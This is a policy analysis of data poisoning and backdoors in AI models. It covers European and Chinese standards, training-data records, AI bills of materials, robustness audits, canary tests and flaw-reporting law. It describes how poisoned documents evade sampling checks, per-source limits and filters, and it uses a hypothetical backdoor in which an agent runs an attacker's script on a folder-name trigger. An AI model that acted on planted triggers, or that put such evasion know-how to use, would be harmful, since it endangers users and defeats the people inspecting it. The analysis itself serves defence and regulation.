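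The European standards body ETSI based a technical specification on the code in April 2025. It then developed the specification into a full European standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. This took about a year, compared with nearly 41 months for the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. ETSI started from a finished text, and no presumption of conformity depended on the result, so companies and governments probably had less reason to argue over each clause.

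EN 304 223 is a European standard but not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so a provider that follows it gains no presumption of conformity in the EU. In Britain it is voluntary unless a contract or another rule makes it compulsory. A buyer can already do this by requiring the standard in a tender.

### How binding are China's standards?

China's binding rule, the 2023 Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services, requires providers to use lawful sources of training data and take effective steps to improve the data's quality, including its accuracy and diversity. The measurable tests are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

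The letters "GB/T" mark a recommended standard, while "GB" alone marks a mandatory one. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, a recommended standard becomes mandatory in practice when regulators refer to it in their enforcement measures. Providers of services that could influence public opinion have to file them with the authorities, and the standard is written to support that process. Its predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, translated by ETO AGORA, called for providers to assess themselves against its criteria and submit a report when they filed.

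How strictly officials apply the new standard is less clear. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubt that officials can enforce the tougher measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. The detailed tests are also in an appendix marked "for reference". A companion standard deals specifically with pretraining and fine-tuning data, but CSET had found no public copy of the final text when it published its translation of the draft.

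### Percentages and samples

The standard requires a provider to assess a random sample from a source before collecting data from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider must not collect from that source. The provider must check the collected data too, with the same 5% limit. It must then filter all of the training data, using methods such as keywords, classifiers or manual checks.

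The appendix describes how an assessor can test the result. For each type of data, such as text or images, people examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable.

The table shows how these checks would treat the 250 documents from the gibberish experiment if someone had hidden them in a corpus of about 260 million.

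| Check | Amount examined | Limit | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source | A random sample of no fixed size | At most 5% banned content | Pass, because random words are not banned content |
| Manual spot check | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | Pass, almost certainly without seeing a poisoned document |
| Software spot check | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable | Pass, although the sample contains about 25 poisoned documents |

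The result for the manual check follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the share of documents that are poisoned and *n* the number that people read. The chance that one random document is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The remaining possibility is that at least one is poisoned:

chance of seeing at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

= 1 − (1 − 250 ÷ 260,000,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0038, or about 0.4%

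An assessor who repeated the check 100 times with fresh samples would probably still find no poisoned documents. To have a 95% chance of finding one, people would have to read about 3.1 million documents. At one a minute, that would take one reader about 26 years of full-time work.

Banerjee and Aarne note that sampling is less likely to catch poisoned documents as corpora grow. For a corpus of 11 trillion tokens, or about 11 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 11,000 that a sample of 4,000 documents includes any of the 250 poisoned ones.

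Examining more data would not be enough to catch the attack. The software check would almost certainly process some of the poisoned documents, but a keyword list of political and criminal terms would not flag random words. Even if the software flagged every poisoned document in the sample, they would make up only 0.0001% of it, far below the 2% that the standard allows.

The poison that made an agent run an attacker's script illustrates the second of these conditions. It consisted of about 500,000 short documents in 100 billion tokens. If the other documents averaged 1,000 tokens, a sample of 4,000 documents would contain about 20 poisoned ones. They would look like plausible technical notes, so a reader would probably accept them all.

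### What the Chinese checks do catch

The manual check is designed to find common problems, and it does this well. If 5% of a corpus were banned content, a sample of 4,000 would contain about 200 bad items and exceed the limit of 160 more than 99% of the time. If the true share were 3%, the corpus would almost always pass. Few inspections in European or American law separate good data from bad as reliably or as cheaply.

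The limit on each source can also stop some deliberate campaigns. The list of banned content includes "false and harmful information", so 2,000 false articles about vaccines on a single website should put that site well over 5%, if the assessor recognises them as false. The same articles spread over 200 websites with 1,000 pages each would make up only 1% of each site. An attacker who knows the rule can stay under the limit by using more sites or by posting on large ones.

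The standard also sets no minimum sample for the source check. If a tenth of a website's pages contain banned material and an assessor reads 20 pages, there is a 39% chance of finding no more than one bad page, which would keep the site within the limit. A "source" can be a single domain or a whole open dataset, so a small hostile website that would fail the check by itself can go unnoticed in a dataset of millions.

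Some of the rules on data origins may be more useful against poisoning than the percentages. A provider that collects its own data must keep records of the collection, and a dataset made of links counts as self-collected. A provider that buys data must refuse it if the seller cannot support its commitments on source, quality and safety. For human-labelled data, the same person cannot both label and review an item, and a reviewer must approve every item used to make the model's answers safer. These labelling rules would make it harder for one dishonest contractor to plant crude poison in the post-training data, though poison that looks like ordinary good answers could still get through.

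The same checks can make the data less reliable in another way. The 29 kinds of banned content include incitement to overthrow the socialist system and material that harms the "national image". CSET says the draft companion standard covers censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule. Removing such text increases the share of official views in the remaining data, and the experiments with Chinese state media suggest that a model would learn from the imbalance. A corpus could therefore score 100% on the standard's test and still be badly skewed.

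### A duty to inspect for backdoors

The standard also requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal promptly with any they find. The American and British rules have no clear counterpart. The requirement applies however the backdoor got there, so nobody has to decide whether a web page was an attack or whether its author was authorised.

The standard is much less exact about backdoors than about content. For content, it specifies that a bank of at least 2,000 questions should test a model's answers, that people and software should each check at least 1,000 responses, and that at least 90% should be acceptable. For backdoors, it sets no number. The assessor checks whether the provider has a technical method for detecting them and has kept records of using it. A provider could therefore pass with a scanner that misses most backdoors, as long as it records the results.

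The standard suggests fine-tuning and machine unlearning as remedies, but unlearning often fails to remove poison. The standard also does not require the provider to show afterwards that the trigger no longer works.

These weaknesses are partly due to timing. The standard is based on a technical document from February 2024, and the authorities issued the final text in April 2025, six months before the study of 250 documents. The duty to inspect has held up better than the percentages because it doesn't specify a method. A provider can meet it with whatever scanner is best at the time, and an official who followed the research could reject a poor one.

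The standard covers generative AI services offered to the public in China. It does not cover a bank that uses a model only internally or an American company that downloads a Chinese model's weights. If the developer put the same model through a Chinese filing for its own chatbot, records of a backdoor inspection should exist. But the standard gives foreign users no right to see them, and American law does not require those users to inspect the model themselves.

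## Training-data records and robustness audits

Several of the rules described so far call for records of training data or evidence that a system resists attack, but few specify what a good record or test contains. Engineers have worked out record-keeping in some detail, but auditing is less developed. Auditing also depends on the records, because without them an auditor can examine only the finished model.

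### What a training-data record contains

A training-data record is an inventory of the data used to train a model, in a form that outsiders can check. The developer starts by listing its sources. For web pages, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the address and time of collection, as the British code does. For machine-written text, they also want a record of which model wrote it, because one method of passing on a hidden preference through ordinary-looking text works only between models that share the same base.

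The developer then calculates a hash for each file, signs the list of hashes, and logs every later change, such as filtering or relabelling. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. Companies that build on the model also receive the record, so they can check their files against the developer's list.

Suppose a contractor supplies past hiring decisions to the company that makes the hiring tool. For simplicity, the file contains one character, which is 1 if the employer hired the applicant and 0 if not. The correct value is 1. The table gives the first eight characters of each hash under SHA-256, a widely used hashing method.

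| What happens | Hash in the record | Hash just before training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 6b86b273 | 6b86b273 | Match |
| Someone changes 1 to 0 after the company records the file | 6b86b273 | 5feceb66 | Mismatch |
| The contractor changes 1 to 0 before the company records the file | 5feceb66 | 5feceb66 | Match |

The check detects the later change but not the contractor's. A signature would not help, because it shows who vouched for a file, not whether its contents are true. The training academy's web pages would also pass the check, since they were already misleading when the crawler copied them.

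An attacker can also escape detection by replacing both a file and its recorded hash. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend using storage that nobody can overwrite, requiring several people to approve any change to a dataset, and regularly recalculating the hashes.

Hashes work for finished models too. An operator can hash the weights on its servers from time to time and compare the result with the developer's, which would reveal that someone had swapped in a poisoned version. During training, however, the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed reference. A developer could save a copy at each step, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to take too much storage. A rough calculation supports them. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and training it on 15 trillion tokens, 10 million at a time, takes 1.5 million steps:

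1,500,000 × 16 gigabytes = 24 million gigabytes

Hashes of all those copies would fit into about 48 megabytes, but an auditor can use a hash only to verify a copy that somebody has kept. The auditor can't easily recreate missing copies, because repeating a training run rarely produces exactly the same weights.

### An independent witness

Most training-data records come from the developer, who may be careless or dishonest. A developer could publish a clean dataset and release a model trained on other data. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that prevents this by training the model itself. The developer uploads the data, the base model and the settings, but cannot run its own code. The platform hashes these inputs, trains the model, hashes the results, and signs a record that links them. In the researchers' tests, the platform reliably detected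 unauthorised changes to the recorded files and added very little computing time.

The prototype restricts developers to classification and regression (predicting a number) with one software library, so nobody could use it to train a large language model. Other projects let developers run their own code on secure hardware that certifies what it ran. This ties developers to particular chips, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware. Even if these systems worked perfectly, the contractor's poisoned file would receive a valid hash and signature.

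### Bills of materials for AI

Software companies already exchange software bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of the components in their products. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the list. The House chairmen want one for Chinese models.

SPDX and CycloneDX are the dominant formats for AI bills of materials (AIBOMs). Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) explain in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* that organisations tend to choose SPDX for licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for tracking vulnerabilities and automating security checks. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has listed the minimum elements that an AIBOM should contain. Many developers publish only a model card, a short description they write themselves.

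| Format | Publisher | Main use | Weakness against poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPDX 3.0 | Linux Foundation | Provenance and licences | Few compulsory fields |
| CycloneDX | OWASP, a software-security foundation | Known vulnerabilities | Planted text is rarely a known vulnerability |
| G7 minimum elements | Cybersecurity agencies of the G7 | Shared expectations for all sectors | Voluntary |
| Model card | The model's developer | A readable summary | Usually nobody verifies it |

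SPDX is the better starting point for provenance. Rajbahadur and colleagues helped write its AI extension, work that ran from 2021 to April 2024 and involved 92 people in 82 meetings. The group considered 103 possible fields and adopted 36. It made only five compulsory for a model and six for a dataset, so that developers could fill them in for real projects. This makes adoption more likely, but a developer can comply while leaving out most of what an investigator would need.

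The G7 agencies moved faster, publishing their minimum elements for AI software bills of materials on 12 May 2026, 11 months after BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the idea. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the document groups the elements into seven clusters. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects to adapt it as AI develops, according to its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). The guidance creates no duty, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following it could help companies meet some obligations under the AI Act.

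Developers do not always provide the information that a standard format calls for. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined about 97,500 bills of materials generated from public models on Hugging Face. The required structure was always complete, but information specific to AI was limited. This is unsurprising, since a tool can fill in a model's name automatically but can't supply facts about the training data that the developer never published. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar pattern in 100 model cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, while several categories that matter for transparency appeared in fewer than half.

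Vandendriessche and colleagues blame low awareness, immature tools and the work of keeping records up to date. They cite a survey in which only about half of respondents had heard of software bills of materials. A law that required only "an AI bill of materials" would therefore produce many valid but nearly empty documents. To avoid this, the law would have to name the fields that matter for poisoning, such as sources, collection dates, suppliers and filtering steps.

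### Trade secrets and copyright

Developers also have reasons to keep complete records private. Their choice of sources is valuable to competitors, and a full list would show copyright owners whom to sue. Vandendriessche and colleagues already describe a growing number of disputes over undisclosed training data, and disclosure could well lead to more. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filtering methods confidential too, because an attacker who knows how a filter works can write poisoned data that passes it.

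These objections to publishing a record are much weaker against keeping one and showing it to an authority. A developer could publish only a hash of its complete record on the day it releases a model. If someone discovers poisoned data a year later, the authority can demand the record and check it against the hash, which would reveal whether the developer had deleted a source. The developer would need to hash the record as a whole. If it published a separate hash for every document, anyone with an identical copy of a document could find out whether it was in the training data. Developers would probably refuse to do that because copyright owners could use the hashes to check for their works.

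A small company can hash a few thousand hiring decisions in seconds, but finding out who labelled them five years ago could take weeks. A rule that applied only to newly collected data would avoid most of that work but leave the oldest and least documented data unrecorded.

### How a robustness audit works

A test produces a measurement, while an audit judges whether all the available evidence supports a particular claim. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) set out 44 requirements for such audits, 43 of which they drew from 74 academic studies. They asked 128 practitioners to rate those 43, and 81.2% of the ratings were favourable.

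That is decent evidence that the list is sensible, but it doesn't show that audits based on it would find problems. About four in five respondents had at most three years' experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and only a third had taken part in such an assessment or audit. Nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in a real audit. They are still useful as a checklist, and the table applies the main ones to the hiring tool.

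| Part of the audit | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Replacing one accredited school with another changes fewer than 1% of shortlisting decisions |
| Scope | The whole tool, including the other developer's model, for CVs in English |
| Threat assumptions | An attacker can publish web pages but cannot alter the company's own data |
| Access | The company's data and code, but only queries to the other developer's model |
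| Test | Compare decisions on pairs of CVs that differ only in the school |
| Acceptance threshold | No changed decision in 299 randomly chosen pairs |
| Repetition | After retraining, a change of base model or a newly published attack |

The number 299 comes from a short calculation. If the tool changed exactly 1% of decisions, the chance of seeing no change in 299 random pairs would be:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495, or just under 5%

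A clean result therefore supports the claim with 95% confidence. The threshold is harsh because a tool that changed only 0.5% of decisions would satisfy the claim and still fail the test about 78% of the time. Testing more pairs and allowing a few changes would be fairer but would cost more. A company could always pass if it chose its threshold after seeing the results. Owotogbe and colleagues want experts to settle such questions while they plan the audit.

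The audit's threat assumptions limit what a pass means. This audit assumes the contractor is honest and, like the school-name test described earlier, would probably miss a secret phrase. The audit report should state these limits so that an employer does not mistake a pass for a general guarantee.

What an audit can find also depends on the auditor's access. Some auditors can only query a model, while others can also inspect its weights or see the data, code and internal test results behind it. Banerjee and Aarne think queries alone are unlikely to uncover backdoors, but a hiring company that gets its model from another developer may be unable to offer its auditor anything more. After two respondents raised this problem, Owotogbe and colleagues added their 44th requirement, under which the auditor must identify the system's dependencies on other companies and explain how limited access weakens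 the conclusion. If confidentiality prevents access, the auditor should state the restriction and any permitted substitute, such as a report from someone who has seen the weights.

Repeating the audit when researchers publish a new attack may be the most valuable requirement for reducing regulatory lag, because it puts a finding into practice without amending the law or the standard. It could also become very expensive, since researchers publish attacks constantly, and one respondent warned against overburdening low-risk systems. Owotogbe and colleagues settled on reassessment after important changes, but somebody must still decide which attacks are important.

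A company with little money can run fewer tests, but it must then narrow its conclusion to match. This is honest, but it puts small firms at a disadvantage with customers who want broad assurances. The burden would be lighter if the original developer paid for one thorough audit of its model and shared the results with every company that builds on it.

### Checks on paperwork

Audits can also fail by examining documents instead of systems. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the Act's demands on high-risk systems into 48 smaller requirements and matches them with 66 ways of checking compliance. Only 13 of the 66 test how a system behaves. The other 53 are "controls", which cover procedures, safeguards and documentation.

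The checks on where data came from are all controls. An assessor confirms that the provider logs changes to its data, tracks versions and describes its sources. For resistance to attack, the mapping lists only red teaming, in which testers simulate attacks. It does not list a test for poisoned training data. The contractor's altered hiring decisions could therefore pass every check on where data came from if the company had logged, versioned and described them properly.

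A trial of the mapping at Scania, a Swedish vehicle maker, assessed a system that detects cyberattacks on the networks inside vehicles. Testers attacked the system with manipulated messages, which is a real test of its resistance in use. For the training data, the mapping calls for records of the vehicles, collection conditions and known limitations. None of the listed steps would show whether someone had tampered with the recorded traffic to teach the detector to treat a particular attack as normal.

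Buscemi and colleagues present the mapping as a reference for others to extend, so the omission is easy to fix in the document. The draft European cybersecurity standard already has a clause on testing resistance to poisoning. Records also have uses that tests do not, such as tracing a poisoned source after someone reports it. The objection is strongest when an authority accepts the records as evidence that the data was clean.

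### Planting poison to test a developer

An inspector can check a developer's defences directly by planting poisoned data and seeing whether the developer finds it. Banerjee and Aarne propose a simple version, called canary testing, in which a developer adds known malicious samples that its filters should catch. If the samples get through, someone may have tampered with the filters. They also recommend government-led exercises, which would test more than the filters.

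An attacker can get past even a very good filter by planting more documents. If 250 documents have to survive, the attacker must plant 250 divided by the share that the filter misses. The last column of the table gives the number of test samples the filter would have to catch, without missing any, to establish each catch rate with 95% confidence.

| Share of poison the filter catches | Documents an attacker must plant | Test samples needed |
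|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,500 | 29 |
| 99% | 25,000 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 2,995 |

A regulator therefore could not determine from an exercise with 100 samples whether a filter catches 99% or 99.9% of poison, although the attacker would need ten times as much poison at the higher rate. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that, even at 99.9%, the poison would need to make up only about 0.0003% of a corpus of 100 trillion tokens. The measured rate also applies only to poison similar to the samples tested.

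The most informative exercise would be blind, because engineers who know that a test is under way will search harder than usual. A few senior people at the company would have to know, to prevent an accident. It would also help to make the planted behaviour harmless, but it must still look like an attack. If the trigger produced a recipe, a filter designed to find dangerous commands could reasonably let it through. The sample could instead teach an agent to download a script from a server the testers control, which would return an empty file.

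The training-data record would also help the company keep the testers' samples out of real training runs. Before the exercise, the testers could deposit the hashes of their samples with someone outside the engineering team. After filtering, the company would delete any remaining sample whose hash matched. If the company had rewritten its web text in the meantime, the hashes would no longer match, and it would need its log of changes to find the altered copies.

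Testing whether a model learns from poisoned data is much harder than testing a filter. Banerjee and Aarne suggest using copies of the training system, since an attack on a real run could waste millions of dollars of computing, though they admit that this makes the exercise less realistic. They are also unsure how to test poisoning during pretraining, because the planted behaviour has to survive all later training. They would start by giving the attackers full access and knowledge of the defences, then remove these advantages in later rounds to find the weakest defence that still works.

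The plan begins with one or two volunteer companies. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. The government would classify the results and share only anonymised lessons. This keeps instructions from attackers, but buyers would not learn which developer did badly. Publishing each developer's catch rate without describing the samples would be a reasonable compromise.

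### Training data as a portfolio of risks

Yalta and Yalta (2026), in *Smart Data Portfolios*, propose regulating the mixture of training data the way financial supervisors regulate banks' investments. A developer would divide its data into categories, such as billing records or location histories, and record what share of training each supplies. Regulators could ban some categories, limit the share of others, and cap the total risk. Within those limits, the developer would choose the mixture that gives the best performance.

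The total risk is a weighted sum of three scores between 0 and 1:

risk = α × unfairness + β × defects in provenance and quality + γ × instability

Unfairness measures how much the model's performance differs between groups of people. Instability measures how much performance changes under ordinary shifts, such as the passage of time. The regulator sets α, β and γ according to how much it cares about each problem.

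Yalta and Yalta illustrate the method with a telecoms company that decides which customers may buy a phone in instalments. With equal weights of one third, they report a risk of 0.081, below a hypothetical cap of 0.10. But the scores in their own table give about 0.023. The table also assigns the riskiest category, traces of customers' behaviour, scores of 0.07, 0.06 and 0.08. A model trained on nothing else would have a risk of:

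(0.07 + 0.06 + 0.08) ÷ 3 = 0.07

Even that model would pass, so the cap in this example excludes nothing, and only a separate 10% limit on behavioural data restricts the company. Yalta and Yalta present the figures as an illustration and leave empirical work for later, so the error doesn't refute the idea, but it shows how easily a regulator could set a precise-looking cap that has no effect.

The comparison with finance does not hold for poisoning. A bank that halves its holding of a risky bond roughly halves its possible loss, but a developer that halves its use of a risky website may still collect the 250 documents an attacker needs. The instability score covers only unintended changes, so a dormant backdoor would not raise it. Finding the best mixture also requires training the model on many mixtures, which is practical for a small credit model but not for a large language model.

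One of the optional extensions is more promising. Yalta and Yalta suggest limiting the combined share of data from connected suppliers, much as bank supervisors limit lending to a single group of companies. A 5% limit per language on outlets controlled by one government would have flagged the Uyghur web text, about a tenth of which came from government-controlled media. An attacker with 250 pages would stay far below any such limit, but an inspector could check compliance from the training-data record alone.

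## Flaw reporting and liability for harm

Most rules on what happens after someone finds a dangerous flaw were written for faulty code and faulty goods. A hypothetical case shows how well they suit poisoned data. A security researcher finds several thousand pages of technical notes in an open dataset of web text. The notes teach AI agents to download and run a script from an unknown server whenever they meet a folder name that a popular photo program uses. Three developers have trained models on the dataset, and a fourth company has built one of those models into a home assistant that manages a family's computer and heating. In a real experiment, Hu and colleagues planted a similar backdoor in small models, with a file path as the trigger.

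### Who may look for the poison

Anyone can read an open dataset, so the researcher can find the notes without permission. Showing that a model learned from them is riskier. If the developer has published the weights, the researcher can test the model on a private computer. If the model is available only over the internet, the researcher has to try to make someone else's system misbehave. The developer's terms may forbid this, and a prosecutor might call it unauthorised access under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

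The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring criminal charges under that act against researchers who work in good faith. The policy does not stop companies from suing. It also does not necessarily cover all AI research, according to an executive quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026). Her company, HackerOne, runs a platform through which businesses receive and reward reports of flaws. An earlier study, summarised by Stanford HAI, found that none of seven leading generative AI developers fully protected outside researchers.

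HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support researchers if someone else does. This agreement binds only those companies, and they can't authorise every useful experiment. To test whether a developer's crawler and filters would let the notes through, the researcher would have to post them on real websites, whose owners haven't agreed to it. Graf and colleagues avoided this problem by editing archived copies of pages.

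### From a faulty line to a faulty model

Software companies have an established routine for handling reported flaws. A researcher who finds one tells the vendor privately or goes through a coordinating body such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University. The vendor confirms the flaw, reserves a number for it in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue and writes a patch. It then publishes the number, ideally together with the patch. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) calls the days between reservation and publication the "disclosure gap", when the vendor knows about the flaw but the public does not. This secrecy is tolerable because it usually ends with a patch that users can install in minutes.

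Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Model developers did better than the rest, with only 8% lacking a channel. Only 18% of all the companies mentioned flaws specific to AI. The policies mentioned data poisoning only seven times, and six of those mentions invited reports of it.

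A backdoor may also fail a company's first check. Piao and colleagues found that some companies reject AI flaws that nobody can reproduce consistently. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor with a rare string as its trigger worked on only 1.8% of single attempts. If an engineer tried it once on each of ten randomly chosen requests, the chance of seeing nothing would be:

(1 − 0.018)¹⁰ ≈ 0.83, or 83%

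The engineer would probably close the report. A useful report on a backdoor therefore has to state how many attempts the researcher made and how many succeeded.

Repair is harder still, because a poisoned model has no single faulty line to patch. A developer can delete the technical notes from the dataset in an afternoon, but the model has already learned from them. Because unlearning is unreliable, the developer may have to retrain the model, which can take months. If the researcher publishes the trigger before then, attackers can use it, but keeping it secret leaves the family unknowingly using a dangerous product.

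The company that sells the home assistant can't retrain the model. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a company in this position add restrictions that limit the attack until the model's developer can act. The home assistant could, for example, refuse to run downloaded scripts. This suggests disclosing the flaw in two steps. The researcher or a coordinator would tell companies about the restriction at once, and publish the trigger only after the developers have replaced their models.

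Replacing the model does not fix what it has already produced. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent whose developer discovers a backdoor nine months after release. Every program the agent wrote in that time is suspect, and somebody has to check or rewrite it.

### Warning the other developers

If the researcher reports the notes to one of the three developers, the other two may never hear of them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who wants to warn everyone has to fill in several forms, which range from 7 to 53 fields.

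Developers' terms can also hinder flaw reporting. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's disclosure policy bars researchers from revealing a flaw to "a third party or to the public" without notice. The company says it supports disclosure and only wants to coordinate the timing. That is reasonable for a bug in Anthropic's own website, but the third parties who need to know about a poisoned dataset include other developers who are about to train on it.

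Longpre and colleagues built a reporting system, FLARE-AI, to reduce the work. The researcher fills in one form with six compulsory fields, and the system can send a machine-readable report to many developers, security agencies and databases. It picks recipients largely by the model named in the report. This works well for a jailbreak that affects five known chatbots, but the researcher in this case knows the dataset but not the models trained on it. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the flaws that spread through shared training data. A trusted coordinator could identify the affected models if developers let it search their training-data records.

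An information-sharing centre could be that coordinator. Banks and electricity companies already exchange warnings about attacks through such centres, and in July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for one for AI. Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to set it up so that the most advanced developers and the national security agencies can share intelligence with each other. A developer could circulate the addresses of the poisoned pages without revealing the rest of its data, and the agencies could add what they know about who owns the server.

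The proposal helps smaller companies much less. The maker of the home assistant is not a frontier developer, so it would still depend on its supplier to pass on the warning. The supplier has a commercial reason to wait until it has a new model to offer.

### What companies must tell the authorities

European law requires companies to report some incidents, but mostly after an attack or after someone has been harmed. The table shows how the main reporting routes would apply to the home assistant's backdoor before anyone has exploited it.

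| Route | Who reports | Who receives the report | Deadline | Is a dormant backdoor reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities, or in some cases the AI Office | 2 to 15 days | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Probably not |
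| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | A national incident-response team and the EU agency ENISA | 24 hours for a first warning | No |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone, voluntarily | Whomever the reporter chooses | None | Yes |

The AI Act's duties depend on a "serious incident". Under the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a fault must lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Momcilovic and colleagues conclude that a harmful output generally does not become a serious incident if a safeguard stops it. So if the home assistant tried to run the script and a filter blocked the command, nobody would have to report the attempt, even though it would be strong evidence of a backdoor.

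*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a dispute over whether companies should also report such near misses. More reports mean more work for companies and for the authorities who read them. This is a serious objection to reporting every strange chatbot answer, but a weak one to reporting a confirmed backdoor in a released model, which should be rare and may affect every product built on that model.

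*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the start date of Article 73 as 2 August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. Until then, it is debatable how far providers must report incidents involving these systems. Pustozerova and colleagues also note that companies need to keep logs for only six months. A backdoor can stay dormant for longer than that, and by then the company may have deleted the evidence of how the backdoor got in or what it did.

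Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies to the most capable models. The Code of Practice gives its signatories 2 to 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). OpenAI told the AI Office about its agent's break-in at Hugging Face. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones.

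The Cyber Resilience Act is faster and, for the home assistant, more relevant. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send a warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix being available. The last deadline suits software, which can often be fixed in days, but if the fix is a retrained model, the final report could be months away.

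Freshfields, a law firm, notes that this duty covers products already in circulation. It also applies when a manufacturer uses someone else's model. CMS, another law firm, sees little legal difference between a product that calls a commercial model over the internet and one that contains an open model. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component will also have to tell whoever makes or maintains the component. The home-assistant company would then have to warn the model's developer, but not the other two developers. This requirement probably does not cover a dataset of web pages, because the law defines a component as software or hardware.

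Outside the EU, companies often have no duty to report serious incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists 105 entries on such incidents, 78 of which record that no rule exists.

### Who pays under the new EU rules

Suppose nobody warns the family. In January 2027 they buy the home assistant, and some months later the script deletes their photographs and turns off the heating during a frost. A pipe bursts and floods the kitchen.

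The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A heating controller that follows instructions from a stranger's web page would have difficulty meeting that standard.

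The family can claim for the kitchen because, as Inside Privacy notes, the Directive covers property damage of any amount. They can also claim for the lost photographs because it covers the destruction of private data. If the script had emptied their bank account, they could not have claimed for the money under the Directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that the Directive does not make a company selling an AI agent under its own brand liable for money the agent loses.

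This limit excludes most victims of the poisoned hiring tool described earlier, because the Directive does not cover the income an applicant loses when they lose a job offer. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October. A leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, but the Act does not give the applicant compensation.

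Several parties had a hand in the family's loss.

| Party | Liable to the family under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Maker of the home assistant | Yes, if the product is defective |
| Developer of the model inside it | Probably, as the maker of a defective component |
| Curator of the open dataset | Probably not, because the Directive does not treat information as a product |
| Attacker who wrote the notes | Not as a manufacturer, though other laws apply if anyone can find the attacker |

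Under Article 13 of the Directive, a manufacturer stays fully liable when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. This rule matters a great deal for poisoning because the attacker is usually anonymous. Without it, the home-assistant company could reduce its liability by blaming someone the family will never find.

The family still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once they present a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, such as its logs and training-data records. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that the defect or link is likely. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and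 Sweden plan to word this threshold more generously, which may conflict with the Directive.

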